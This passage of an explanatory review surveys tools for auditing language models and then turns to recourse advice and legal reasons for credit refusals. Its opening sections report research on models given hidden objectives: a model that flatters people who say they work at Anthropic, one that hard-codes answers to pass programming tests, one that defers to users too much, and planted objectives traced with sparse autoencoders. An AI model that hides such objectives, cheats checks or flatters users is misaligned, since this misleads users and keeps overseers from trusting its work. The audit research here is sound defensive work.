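| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders helped little overall on any of the four types of model, though they were useful in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government. But with two of the tools that use only the model's output, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues used this model and eleven others to develop their tools, so the improvement may be smaller on an unfamiliar model.

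In the behaviour most like the invented trigger, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent find it. But when the agent had the model write user messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The internal tools that read the model's activity probably failed because they used 50 generic prompts. If a trigger appears in 5 of 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 50 misses it 78 per cent of the time, and no way of reading the model's activity on those prompts can make up for that.

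Some tools found evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. A human auditor might do better, as might a stronger agent than the one in this study, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

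With other tools, the agent sometimes missed behaviours it would have found by itself. Petri's summaries helped it identify excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 through conversation, but it recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It had read the summaries and asked the model far fewer questions of its own. An auditor can avoid this by running separate searches with different tools and then combining the leads.

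The game counted one correct guess in ten as success and did not penalise the nine wrong ones, so it measures how well a tool suggests hypotheses. That suits the search stage of an audit, but an audit report in which nine of ten accusations were false would not be useful.

### Whether these results carry over to natural behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested similar tools on behaviour that nobody had implanted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent flag unexpected answers. In a second stage, an agent changed the prompts to find out why. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that picks random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

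These experiments were the basis for a prediction test, in which another model read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It could also consult one of three tools for examining the studied model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder listed active features, an activation oracle answered questions about the activity, and a natural-language autoencoder described it in words. For the 1,294 cases, the table shows the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen change that had this effect than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

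| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools mostly made predictors more likely to say that a change would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on changes that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on those that didn't. These shifts roughly cancel in an overall score, but an auditor would care more about the first. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm and the two kinds of change are equally common, the tool increases the total harm from errors by about a third, unless the auditor lowers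 her threshold to compensate.

The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for three of the 479 prompt changes that did affect the behaviour. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, the model filled in a channel name the user had never mentioned, "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

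Attribution is meant to identify which of the features a model represents cause its behavior, but the study did not test it. All three tools show what the model represents. Karvonen and colleagues also barred predictors from altering the prompt or the model's internals, because that would have amounted to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The study's result is evidence against inferring causes from active features, but it does not show whether gradients or ablation inside the model would have helped.

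Karvonen and colleagues suggest that similar tools did better in games with implanted behaviours because narrow training tends to leave a concept active even when it is irrelevant to the prompt. An auditor can find a model's secret word, for instance, by listing the concepts active at the start of its reply and picking out those that the prompt doesn't contain. When behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* is consistent with this, finding that behavioural changes from such training are geometrically concentrated in the model's weights. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged more diffusely.

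Success on implanted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on natural ones. The negative result has limits too, because many behaviours in the prediction study were everyday mistakes, and a hidden objective acquired during main training might leave traces unlike those of either mistakes or implanted behaviours. The study also excluded behaviours that occurred in fewer than 30 per cent of responses to their prompts.

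### Locating a mechanism inside the model

Sparse-autoencoder features are hard to compare between models, because each new model needs a new autoencoder and new labels. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one set of features on a panel of four models and reuse it. For a new model, they fit only a linear map *D* from the shared features *z* to the model's internal activity *h*. They then train a small autoencoder on whatever the map fails to reproduce:

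$$r = h - Dz.$$

Anything peculiar to the new model should end up in *r*. The test used two models, each with three planted objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six combinations of model and random seed. On one of the models, the best related feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a method that compares two models.

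That is a clear improvement in locating an objective, but not in discovering one, because Wu and Che already knew which prompts brought the objective out. They ranked features by comparing those prompts with prompts that didn't. The remainder *r* also contains much ordinary activity, since the shared features left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained in one model and 73 per cent in the other. And a stereotype shared by every model in the panel would count as normal and never appear in *r*.

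Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions in *r* stopped the planted objectives completely. The objectives never appeared on unrelated prompts, before or after suppression, so those results don't show whether suppression damaged anything else. Wu and Che note that suppression can make answers generic. A better control would suppress six random directions equally strongly.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's internal components, such as its attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Testing every component separately is slow, and gradients can pick out the wrong ones. The method instead learns the ranking from pairs of inputs that should get different answers. At each training step, it draws a random number *k*, leaves roughly the *k* highest-scoring components as they are on the first input, and replaces the activity of the rest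 with their activity on the second. It then adjusts the scores so that the kept components preserve the answer to the first input. Because *k* varies, the method learns a single ranking that works for both small and large sets of components.

They evaluate a set of *k* components by the model's preference *d* for the original answer over the alternative:

$$\text{Faith}(k)=\frac{d_k-d_0}{d_{\text{all}}-d_0}.$$

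A value of 1 means the set produces the same preference as the whole model. On a public benchmark that averages this measure over sets of different sizes, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. Sets that reproduced the model exactly would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the chosen components often favoured the answer far more strongly than the whole model does, so a method can score higher by finding components that promote an answer than by describing the model accurately. Arora and colleagues recognise that the measure has no upper limit and add a second measure, which gives higher scores to small sets that still give the right answer. On that measure, integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better than Matryoshka attribution.

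The method also learns one score per component for a whole dataset. A mechanism that matters in 5 of 1,000 pairs would hardly affect the ranking, for the same reason that the mean hid the trigger phrase. An auditor should therefore use the method after finding a trigger, on pairs of prompts with and without the trigger.

### Tracing an agent's actions

Some audits examine a model's actions rather than its writing. An AI agent that handles bookings might cancel a flight, and an auditor may ask which company policy led it to cancel, or where it got the reservation number. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, each with one source step in the agent's history that human reviewers helped to check. The attribution takes the auditor's question into account because one action can have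 several sources.

The method compares the agent's action with an alternative that omits the part in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number. It computes the gradient of the preference between the two for every token in the history, gives more weight to tokens related to the question, and adds up the scores within each step. Three small models do this separately, and if their top steps differ, a language model chooses among their candidates. The method found the correct source for 64.5 per cent of held-out questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that read the whole history, found it for 60.4 per cent.

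These gradients come from the small models, not from the agent under audit. Liu and colleagues state that their method traces the visible history, not the agent's internal causes. If the agent cancelled the flight because of a hidden objective, the history might not contain the reason, but the method would still name a step. The method is useful for checking where information came from and which policy applied. To find out whether a step caused the action, the auditor has to change that step and rerun the agent.

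### Searching first and replicating afterwards

An auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for can proceed as follows.

1. Collect cases as widely as possible, including rare groups and real conversations, with at least 3/*p* cases for a behaviour that affects a share *p*.
2. Compute attributions for each case without smoothing, and rank features by their maximum as well as their mean.
3. Rerun the explainer on the highest-ranked cases and drop leads that disappear.
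4. Change the suspected cause and record what the model does, with an equally large random change as a control.
5. Repeat any successful experiment on new cases, and have someone else repeat it.

Laboratory tests can't anticipate everything that users will ask. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use, and proposes finding them from how users respond.

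The order of the steps also matters. If the auditor required stability from the start, keeping only features that ranked near the top in two separate samples of 100 prompts, she would usually discard the trigger phrase, because it would appear in both samples only 16 per cent of the time. If she finds the phrase before testing for stability, she can add it to as many new prompts as she likes, and the effect will replicate every time.

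Searching widely also produces many false leads, which is why the auditor needs the last step. If 4 of 200 leads are real, and each experiment confirms 90 per cent of real causes and 5 per cent of false ones, the first round leaves her with an average of 3.6 real findings and 9.8 false ones. A second round on new cases leaves 3.2 real and 0.5 false. The experiments need not be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1.90 per investigation, which covered an AI agent that ran 10 to 15 experiments and the checks on its work, but not the cost of running the model under study. At that price, investigating 200 leads would cost about $380.

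The experiment is easier to design for a forbidden feature. To check whether a model relies on age, the auditor changes the age in each application, leaves everything else alone and counts the decisions that change. She should break down the results by group, since a penalty that applies only to self-employed people over 60 may barely affect the average. If the lender has removed age from the data, the model may infer it from the length of an applicant's credit history. Changing that length will show whether the model uses it, but not whether it is a proxy for age. To determine that, she needs to know whether a long history still predicts repayment among people of the same age.

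Lee and colleagues' case for reproducible explanations also applies to audits, where there may be no visible error to check a discovery against. They list three common problems with internal features: changing one may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour. The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the text used to train it. In one study they cite, a refusal feature identified in chat conversations failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

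An auditor does not need stable attributions during the search, but others must be able to reproduce her finding. Suppose she finds that adding a certain phrase raises the rate of product recommendations from 2 to 90 per cent. The company, a regulator or a rival laboratory can check that claim without her autoencoder or her random seeds, and its truth does not depend on whether her list of attributions changes on the next run.

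This answer fails when the auditor can't run the experiment, as when she suspects that a model behaved well because it recognised a test but never said so. Karvonen and colleagues cite this as a case where no clean change to the prompt would settle the matter. The internal evidence must then support the finding alone, so she should repeat the analysis with an autoencoder trained on different text and with a different type of tool, and report how often the results agree. Agreement would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because the tools could share an error. An audited party can also influence what explanations show.

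## Telling people what they can change to get a different decision

An applicant who is refused a loan can't check an explanation the way a developer or an auditor can. To find out whether paying off a debt would change the decision, she has to pay it off and apply again, which may take months.

### Why advice should be stable

Part of the case for stability is fairness between applicants. If a lender tells one of two people with almost identical finances to borrow for longer and the other to borrow for less time, both have reason to think the advice is arbitrary. According to Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, the usual argument for input stability in recourse is that similar people should get similar options.

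Advice also has to stay valid long enough for the applicant to act on it. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that improving a debt-to-income ratio can take months and earning a degree takes years. A recommendation that depends on random variation in one training run may be wrong by the time the applicant has followed it.

Finally, people plan changes much larger than those a gradient describes. The applicant in the invented loan model earns $40,000 and owes $30,000. The gradient for her debt is zero, even though paying off $20,000 would get her the loan. An explanation averaged over a wider range would be more useful to her, much as the robust explanations were more useful in Nofshin and colleagues' what-if task.

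### When one list cannot be both stable and useful

Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution recourse sensitive if it always points towards a change that would help, provided the person can make such a change. They proved that for some models no attribution can be both recourse sensitive and continuous (free of jumps between neighbouring inputs).

Suppose a lender approves loans of up to 12 months or at least 60 months, and applicants can change the length they request by up to 30 months. An applicant who requests 25 months can get approved only by shortening the loan, so her score for length must be negative, while one who requests 45 months can get approved only by lengthening it, so his score must be positive. If the score changes continuously with loan length, it must be zero somewhere between 30 and 42 months. An applicant who requests that length could get approved by changing it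 in either direction, but a score of zero doesn't indicate either one.

Smoothing doesn't solve this. For the function *f*(*x*) = *x*², SmoothGrad gives a score of 2*x* however much noise it adds. At *x* = 0 the score is zero, although a large enough step in either direction would raise the output as much as the person needs.

Recourse and stability don't conflict if any mixture of two approved profiles is also approved, as with a linear model. The nearest approved profile then shifts gradually as the applicant's data change. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues prioritize recourse over stability and suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single direction. An applicant who asks for a 35-month loan and one who asks for 37 months would then both learn that they could shorten the loan to 12 months or lengthen it to 60.

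### Scoring features by whether changing them works

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, drop the question of how much each feature contributed. They ask what share of the feasible changes to one feature would turn a refusal into an approval. For feature *j* of applicant *x*, the responsiveness score is

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\;\big|\;a\in A_j(x)\bigr),$$

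where *A*ⱼ(*x*) contains every feasible change to that feature, along with any knock-on effects on other features.

In one example, the model rejects an applicant who is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. The first step is to list what she could change, one feature at a time, and the second is to run the model on each altered application.

| Feature | Feasible change | Decision | Responsiveness |
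|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | Down to 2 | Approve | 2/3 |
| | Down to 1 | Refuse | |
| | Down to 0 | Approve | |
| Guarantor | Add one | Approve | 1 |
| Age | None | – | 0 |

The score of 2/3 treats the three changes as equally likely, but the applicant will make only one of them. If she pays off two loans and keeps one, the lender will refuse her again. So she needs to know both the score and which numbers of loans would get her approved.

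In the invented loan model, suppose the applicant could pay off 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 dollars of debt, or earn up to 20,000 dollars more. The second and third payments would raise her score from 4 to 8 and 12, above the threshold of 7, so debt has a responsiveness of 2/3. The largest pay rise would bring her score only to 6, so income has a responsiveness of 0. The gradient gave the opposite ranking, with income above debt.

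Computing the scores requires rules about which changes are feasible. Age can't fall, for instance, and an account history can't grow by two years unless the applicant also ages two years. Where a feature has only a few possible values, Cheon and colleagues test them all. Otherwise they test a random sample of 500 feasible changes. If all 500 fail, they can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of feasible changes would work, although the sample could still miss a very narrow range of successful values.

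### What attributions told refused borrowers

Cheon and colleagues compared responsiveness scores with SHAP and LIME on three lending datasets, with each explanation naming up to four features. On the HELOC data, which cover 5,842 applicants for home equity credit, a logistic regression refused 56.1 per cent of applicants. Of those, 41.0 per cent could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8 per cent only by changing several together, and 22.2 per cent could not get approval through any feasible change. With XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, 53.1 per cent of refused applicants could not get approval through any feasible change.

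For the logistic regression, 77.3 per cent of SHAP explanations and 92.7 per cent of LIME explanations included no feature that could change the outcome on its own. These figures overstate how often the methods failed, because 59 per cent of refused applicants had no such feature. Among the other 41 per cent, SHAP identified at least one for a little over half and LIME for about a sixth.

An obvious remedy is to remove features that nobody can change, such as age, before picking the top four. It helped, but not enough.

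| Data (logistic regression) | Could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP named one that worked | SHAP, immutable features removed | LIME named one that worked | LIME, immutable features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% | 8.3% | 40.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% | 34.5% | 44.0% |

Even after filtering, only 0.2 per cent of SHAP explanations on HELOC consisted entirely of features that the applicant could change to get a different decision. Some contained no such features. This doesn't necessarily mean SHAP is wrong about the model, since a feature can account for much of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score even if changing it wouldn't be enough to get her approved.

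Explanations built from responsiveness scores contained only features that applicants could change to get a different decision, but this was guaranteed because the method selects only such features. Most refused HELOC applicants got no explanation, because no single change would help them. A US lender must still give those people its reasons for refusing them, so it can't rely on responsiveness scores alone.

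#### Amounts and directions

Changing a feature may reverse a decision, but only at unexpected values. Cheon and colleagues repeated part of the study with Give Me Some Credit's original continuous values and an XGBoost model. One applicant was using 99 per cent of her available credit. The model would approve her below 50.4 per cent or between 65.1 and 67.7 per cent, so she would get the loan if she cut her use to 66 per cent but not if she cut it further to 55 per cent. Another applicant earned 4,100 dollars a month and could get approval only by earning at least 581 dollars less.

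Monthly income appeared in 48.1 per cent of SHAP explanations, but changing income alone could bring approval in only about a fifth of those. In 10.7 per cent of cases, income had to fall for the application to be approved. Under 7 per cent of SHAP and LIME explanations included even one feature for which a change could bring approval, kept doing so past some threshold and went in the direction people would expect, and no explanation consisted only of such features.

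A lender shouldn't advise an applicant to earn less, even if the model would give them a higher score for it. That result points to a fault in the model, and it is better to report it to the developers, who can retrain the model with a rule that more income never lowers the score.

### What a particular person can change

The rules in these experiments apply to everyone, so they don't account for an applicant who can't increase her hours because she cares for a parent. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, studied such individual limits using simulated loan applications modelled on German Credit, with four changeable features: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. For each applicant, they picked at random which of the four she could change.

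Two methods searched for changes. An exhaustive search accepted only realistic results, meaning profiles at least as common in the data as the applicant's current one. A faster neural network favored realistic results but could return unrealistic ones.

| Features the person can change | Exhaustive search: found a realistic route to approval | Neural network: found a route | Neural network: realistic result |
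|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

A lender that looked only at the third column would think nearly everyone with two changeable features could get a different decision, but about half the suggested profiles were unrealistic. The exact figures depend on simulated limits on what people can change, and real limits probably aren't random. People with little money may be unable to change the features that matter most. When Budde and colleagues made the limits depend only on race, a gap appeared between racial groups in the effort recourse required.

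They recommend asking applicants about their limits before computing any advice. Asking only which changes a person would prefer isn't enough. When the exhaustive search took account of ranked preferences, it still recommended a least-preferred change to between 39 and 49 per cent of people, down from 61 per cent. If some of those changes were impossible rather than unwelcome, the advice would be useless. Software can enforce limits once they are specified. *ElliCE* (2026), for example, can hold a feature fixed or let it move in only one direction, such as allowing education to rise but not fall.

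### How advice expires

Even advice that is feasible and correct today can fail after the lender retrains its model. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) computed advice from one logistic regression and tested it on another trained on later small-business loan data. Advice from two standard methods always or almost always worked on the first model, but only 31 per cent of one method's advice and 16 per cent of the other's worked on the second.

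How often a model update invalidates recommendations varies greatly between models. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) reports that, in one test on bail data, an update invalidated 96.6 per cent of recommendations for a logistic regression and none for a boosted tree ensemble. Standard methods look for the smallest change that would produce a different decision. This usually puts the applicant just past the decision threshold, where a slight shift in the model is enough to reverse the result.

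Advice can also become outdated when the model stays the same. De Toni and colleagues studied applicants whose circumstances follow a trend, for instance because of inflation. They showed that a change calculated from today's data can later fail to change the decision, and that methods designed to tolerate uncertainty about the applicant's data can fail too. Their method does better, but it needs a reasonable forecast of the trend.

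Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the company tells rejected candidates to post more often, many will use tools that post automatically. Activity then stops indicating skill, the next model gives it no weight, and the candidates who followed the advice are rejected again. Advising them to get a master's degree is different because studying for it improves their skills.

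König and colleagues tested this on college admissions data, refitting the model on data in which a third of the people had followed its advice. Those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 per cent when the advice targeted a sign of ability, but did not fall when it targeted a cause. The researchers had set the assumed effort of each change so that standard methods would target the sign, so the 80 per cent drop shows how bad the problem can get, but not its typical size. They also construct a case in which advice that targets causes fails.

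### What robust advice guarantees and what it costs

Robust recourse methods look for a change that will survive an update. The method of Upadhyay and colleagues, ROAR, considers a set Δ of possible shifts in the model's weights and plans for the worst of them:

$$x''=\arg\min_{x''}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\bigl(f_{w+\delta}(x''),\,1\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x'').$$

Here ℓ penalises profiles that the shifted model would refuse, *c* is the applicant's effort, and λ sets how much effort counts.

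For a linear score the worst case has a simple form. If every weight can move by up to *d*, the lowest score that profile *x* can receive is

$$w^{\top}x-d\sum_i |x_i| .$$

A lender might score applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both in tens of thousands of dollars, and approve anyone who scores at least 2. An applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars and debts of 30,000 could get approved today by paying off 10,000. To be approved even if both weights move against her by 0.25, she needs 1.75 × 4 − 3.25 × debt to be at least 2. Her debt must fall to about 15,400 dollars, so she has to pay off about 14,600, which is 46 per cent more.

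Upadhyay and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. The table compares ROAR with whichever of their two standard methods had the lower cost, again for logistic regression. Cost is the total change across features, with continuous features measured in standard deviations. The last two columns divide the cost by the share of advice that still worked, to give the effort per successful applicant.

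| What changed in the data | Standard: cost | Standard: still worked | ROAR: cost | ROAR: still worked | Standard: effort per success | ROAR: effort per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, after corrections | 0.85 | 53% | 3.13 | 94% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Small-business loans, later years | 1.50 | 16% | 3.14 | 98% | 9.4 | 3.2 |
| Student grades, another school | 5.29 | 43% | 10.88 | 67% | 12.3 | 16.2 |

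On the small-business loans, robust advice was clearly worth having. On German Credit, following it took more than three times the effort and less than doubled the chance of success. Effort per success is a crude measure because it leaves out the harm a second refusal does beyond the wasted work. But it shows that a lender should measure how often its own model updates invalidate advice before asking every applicant to do more.

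Robust methods also protect less than their name suggests. The protection covers only the shifts in Δ, and ROAR handles a neural network by approximating it with a linear model near the applicant, so an error in the approximation can undo the protection. For neural networks on the corrected German Credit data, Upadhyay and colleagues found that 72 per cent of ROAR's advice still worked, compared with 94 per cent for logistic regression. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) independently tested two versions of the same data and got 68 per cent for ROAR and 34 per cent for PROBE, another robust method. They tested at most 50 applicants per setting, so differences of a few points mean little.

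Robust advice can also be hard to follow. On the COMPAS reoffending data, ROAR's advice changed all seven features for every person, whereas a standard method's changed one. On Give Me Some Credit, with a neural network, ROAR's recommended changes were nearly ten times as large as the standard method's, although all of ROAR's advice worked on the original model and only 70 per cent of the standard method's did.

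Better algorithms can reduce the effort that robust recourse demands. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives a method that provably finds the robust change that takes the least effort for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, under more restricted model shifts. But even an optimal method can't remove the margin that the guarantee requires.

#### Who should carry the burden

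Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that these methods rely entirely on the applicant's effort to protect advice against the lender's decisions. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, they found that more robust advice generally pushed people towards profiles that were mostly approved in the data, which tend to be those of the majority. Differences between demographic groups in the effort required usually grew too. Some methods kept requiring more effort after the share of advice that stayed valid had reached its maximum.

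They propose that the lender share the burden. Several retrained models are usually about equally accurate, so it can deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If a random model honours one person's advice with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent models does is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

With *p* = 0.7 and three models, the chance that the advice still works under at least one of them is 97 per cent. But that is the chance for one applicant, and the lender has to choose a single model for everyone. If 20 people each had an independent 70 per cent chance, all 20 pieces of advice would still work under a given model less than once in a thousand times. In experiments that chose one model for everybody, Ganesh and colleagues still found that picking from 10 candidates raised the share of advice that kept working, and picking from 100 raised it further. The gains were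 largest where about half of the advice would have kept working anyway.

A simpler option is for the lender to promise the result. Until a stated date, it could use the old model to judge returning applicants who have followed its advice. The lender would then bear the risk that the old model was wrong about them, but it can bear that risk better than an applicant who has spent her savings on following the advice.

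### A procedure for giving advice

1. Ask the applicant what she can't change, and by how much she could change the rest.
2. Search all feasible combinations of changes, to find out whether the refusal is fixed. If it is, tell her so and alert the developers.
3. Compute the responsiveness of each feature and record which amounts work. If no single feature works, look for the smallest combination that does.
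4. Test each candidate on retrained models and with small errors in her other data.
5. Give her more than one option where possible, and state the amount, the direction and the date until which the advice holds.

For the applicant in the invented loan model, the cheapest change that works is to reduce her debt to 12,500 dollars, which gives a score of exactly 4 × (3 − 1.25) = 7. If her income turns out to be 5 per cent lower than recorded, the score is 6.65 and the lender refuses her. With a debt of 10,000 dollars, the same error leaves her with 7.6. Cheon and colleagues define a version of the responsiveness score for this purpose, which takes the worst result over small changes in the other features:

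$$\mu_j^{\text{robust}}(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\varepsilon}\Pr\bigl(f(x+a+\delta)=\text{approve}\;\big|\;a\in A_j(x)\bigr),$$

where δ leaves feature *j* alone.

The retraining test needs more than a handful of models. If 19 out of 20 retrained models approve the changed application, the true approval rate could still be as low as 75 per cent. The lender needs 59 approvals out of 59 to be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of such models would approve. Ganesh and colleagues trained 100 models for each run, which takes little compute for the small models common in lending.

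Retraining on today's data can't show how next year's data will differ, so the lender should also test its advice on past models. It can take the model it used two years ago, compute the advice it would have given, and check whether applicants who followed that advice would have been approved under each later model. If 95 per cent of the advice still worked after six months but only 70 per cent after a year, six months is a reasonable validity period to state.

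The applicant's letter might then say that she will qualify if she reduces her total debt from 30,000 dollars to 10,000 or less by 30 June, provided her income stays above 38,000. Most people would expect a pay rise to help, so the letter should also say that a rise of up to 20,000 dollars would not be enough by itself.

### The harm from each wrong choice

Suppose the lender cares only about stability and sends every refused applicant the same list, with income first and debt second, even when it reruns the method or changes the model. The applicant takes a second job and raises her income to $60,000 over a year. Her score rises from 4 to 6, and the lender refuses her again. If the lender had 1,000 refused applicants like those in the HELOC experiment, about 220 of them would get the list even though they could not feasibly change the decision.

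Now suppose the lender only wants its advice to be accurate on the day it gives it, and tells her to pay off 17,500 dollars, the smallest amount that works. She does so in eight months, but by then the lender has retrained its model, which now computes income × (2.9 − min(debt, 2)). Her score is 6.6, so she doesn't get the loan even though she did what the lender asked. If the lender had told her to pay off 20,000 dollars, she would have scored 7.6.

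The second applicant is better off than the first, since paying off another 1,000 dollars would get her the loan. This is a good reason to make sure that advice works before trying to make it last. But advice that stops working when the model changes doesn't always leave people so close to the decision they want. The candidate who filled his GitHub page with automatic posts has gained nothing that counts under the new model, and he would have to start again with the degree.

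## Giving the reasons that the law requires

A lender that refuses an applicant has to state its reasons, even if nothing the applicant could do would change the decision. Those reasons describe a past decision, unlike advice on recourse, which predicts a future one.

The main US and EU provisions on credit refusals explicitly require the reasons given to be accurate. They do not require those reasons to stay the same when the model or the application changes slightly. Many people who work on credit models nevertheless assume that consistency matters most. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025), for example, describes clear and consistent reasons as something regulators require.

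### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and since 1976 it has also required them to give reasons for refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, which implements the Act. Under the CFPB's official interpretation of the section on notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

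The lender may list only factors that its scoring system used, and it can't leave out any that was a principal reason. It must disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how that reason relates to creditworthiness.

Several provisions rule out reasons that are consistent but wrong. A lender can't simply copy the key factors that accompany an applicant's credit score, because its own decision may have been made for other reasons. If it automatically refuses applicants with a past bankruptcy, it must disclose the bankruptcy as a reason. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment.

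The rule closest to a consistency requirement covers how a lender selects reasons. The lender may list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. This limits how much the results can differ between methods, but it doesn't require similar applicants to receive similar reasons.

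The lender need not explain how a factor counted against an applicant, so listing "length of residence" is enough. The official interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but states that giving more than four is unlikely to help. Because the list is so short, a small change in how factors are ranked can change which reasons the applicant receives.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) considered lenders that tick a reason on a sample form even when none of the listed reasons is accurate.

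The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as part of a withdrawal of 67 documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave the general reasons that it now issues guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, and that it is cutting back its enforcement. It did not criticize the circulars on algorithms in particular, and it said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

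The duties in the circulars came from the Act and from Regulation B, which remain in force. The 2022 circular quoted a comment on the regulation's sample forms that bars a lender from simply ticking the closest reason if the form doesn't list the real one. States and other federal agencies can also take action against many of the same lenders.

In April 2026 the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the regulation's provisions on disparate impact (neutral-looking policies that disproportionately harm a protected group), statements that discourage people from applying, and special purpose credit programmes. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's web page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notification of adverse action among the topics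 covered. Shanklin and colleagues likewise conclude that the rule left the notice requirement in place.

The 2026 rule arguably makes accurate reasons more important. Under the amended regulation, lenders no longer face liability for neutral policies with unequal effects, but they still may not treat someone worse because of her race or sex. Shanklin and colleagues note that notices mainly deter this direct discrimination, because a lender that must give its real reasons would have to admit to it. If the lender could list an innocuous reason instead, the notice would not deter it.

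### What EU law requires

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. When she tried to enforce that decision, another court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to tell her.

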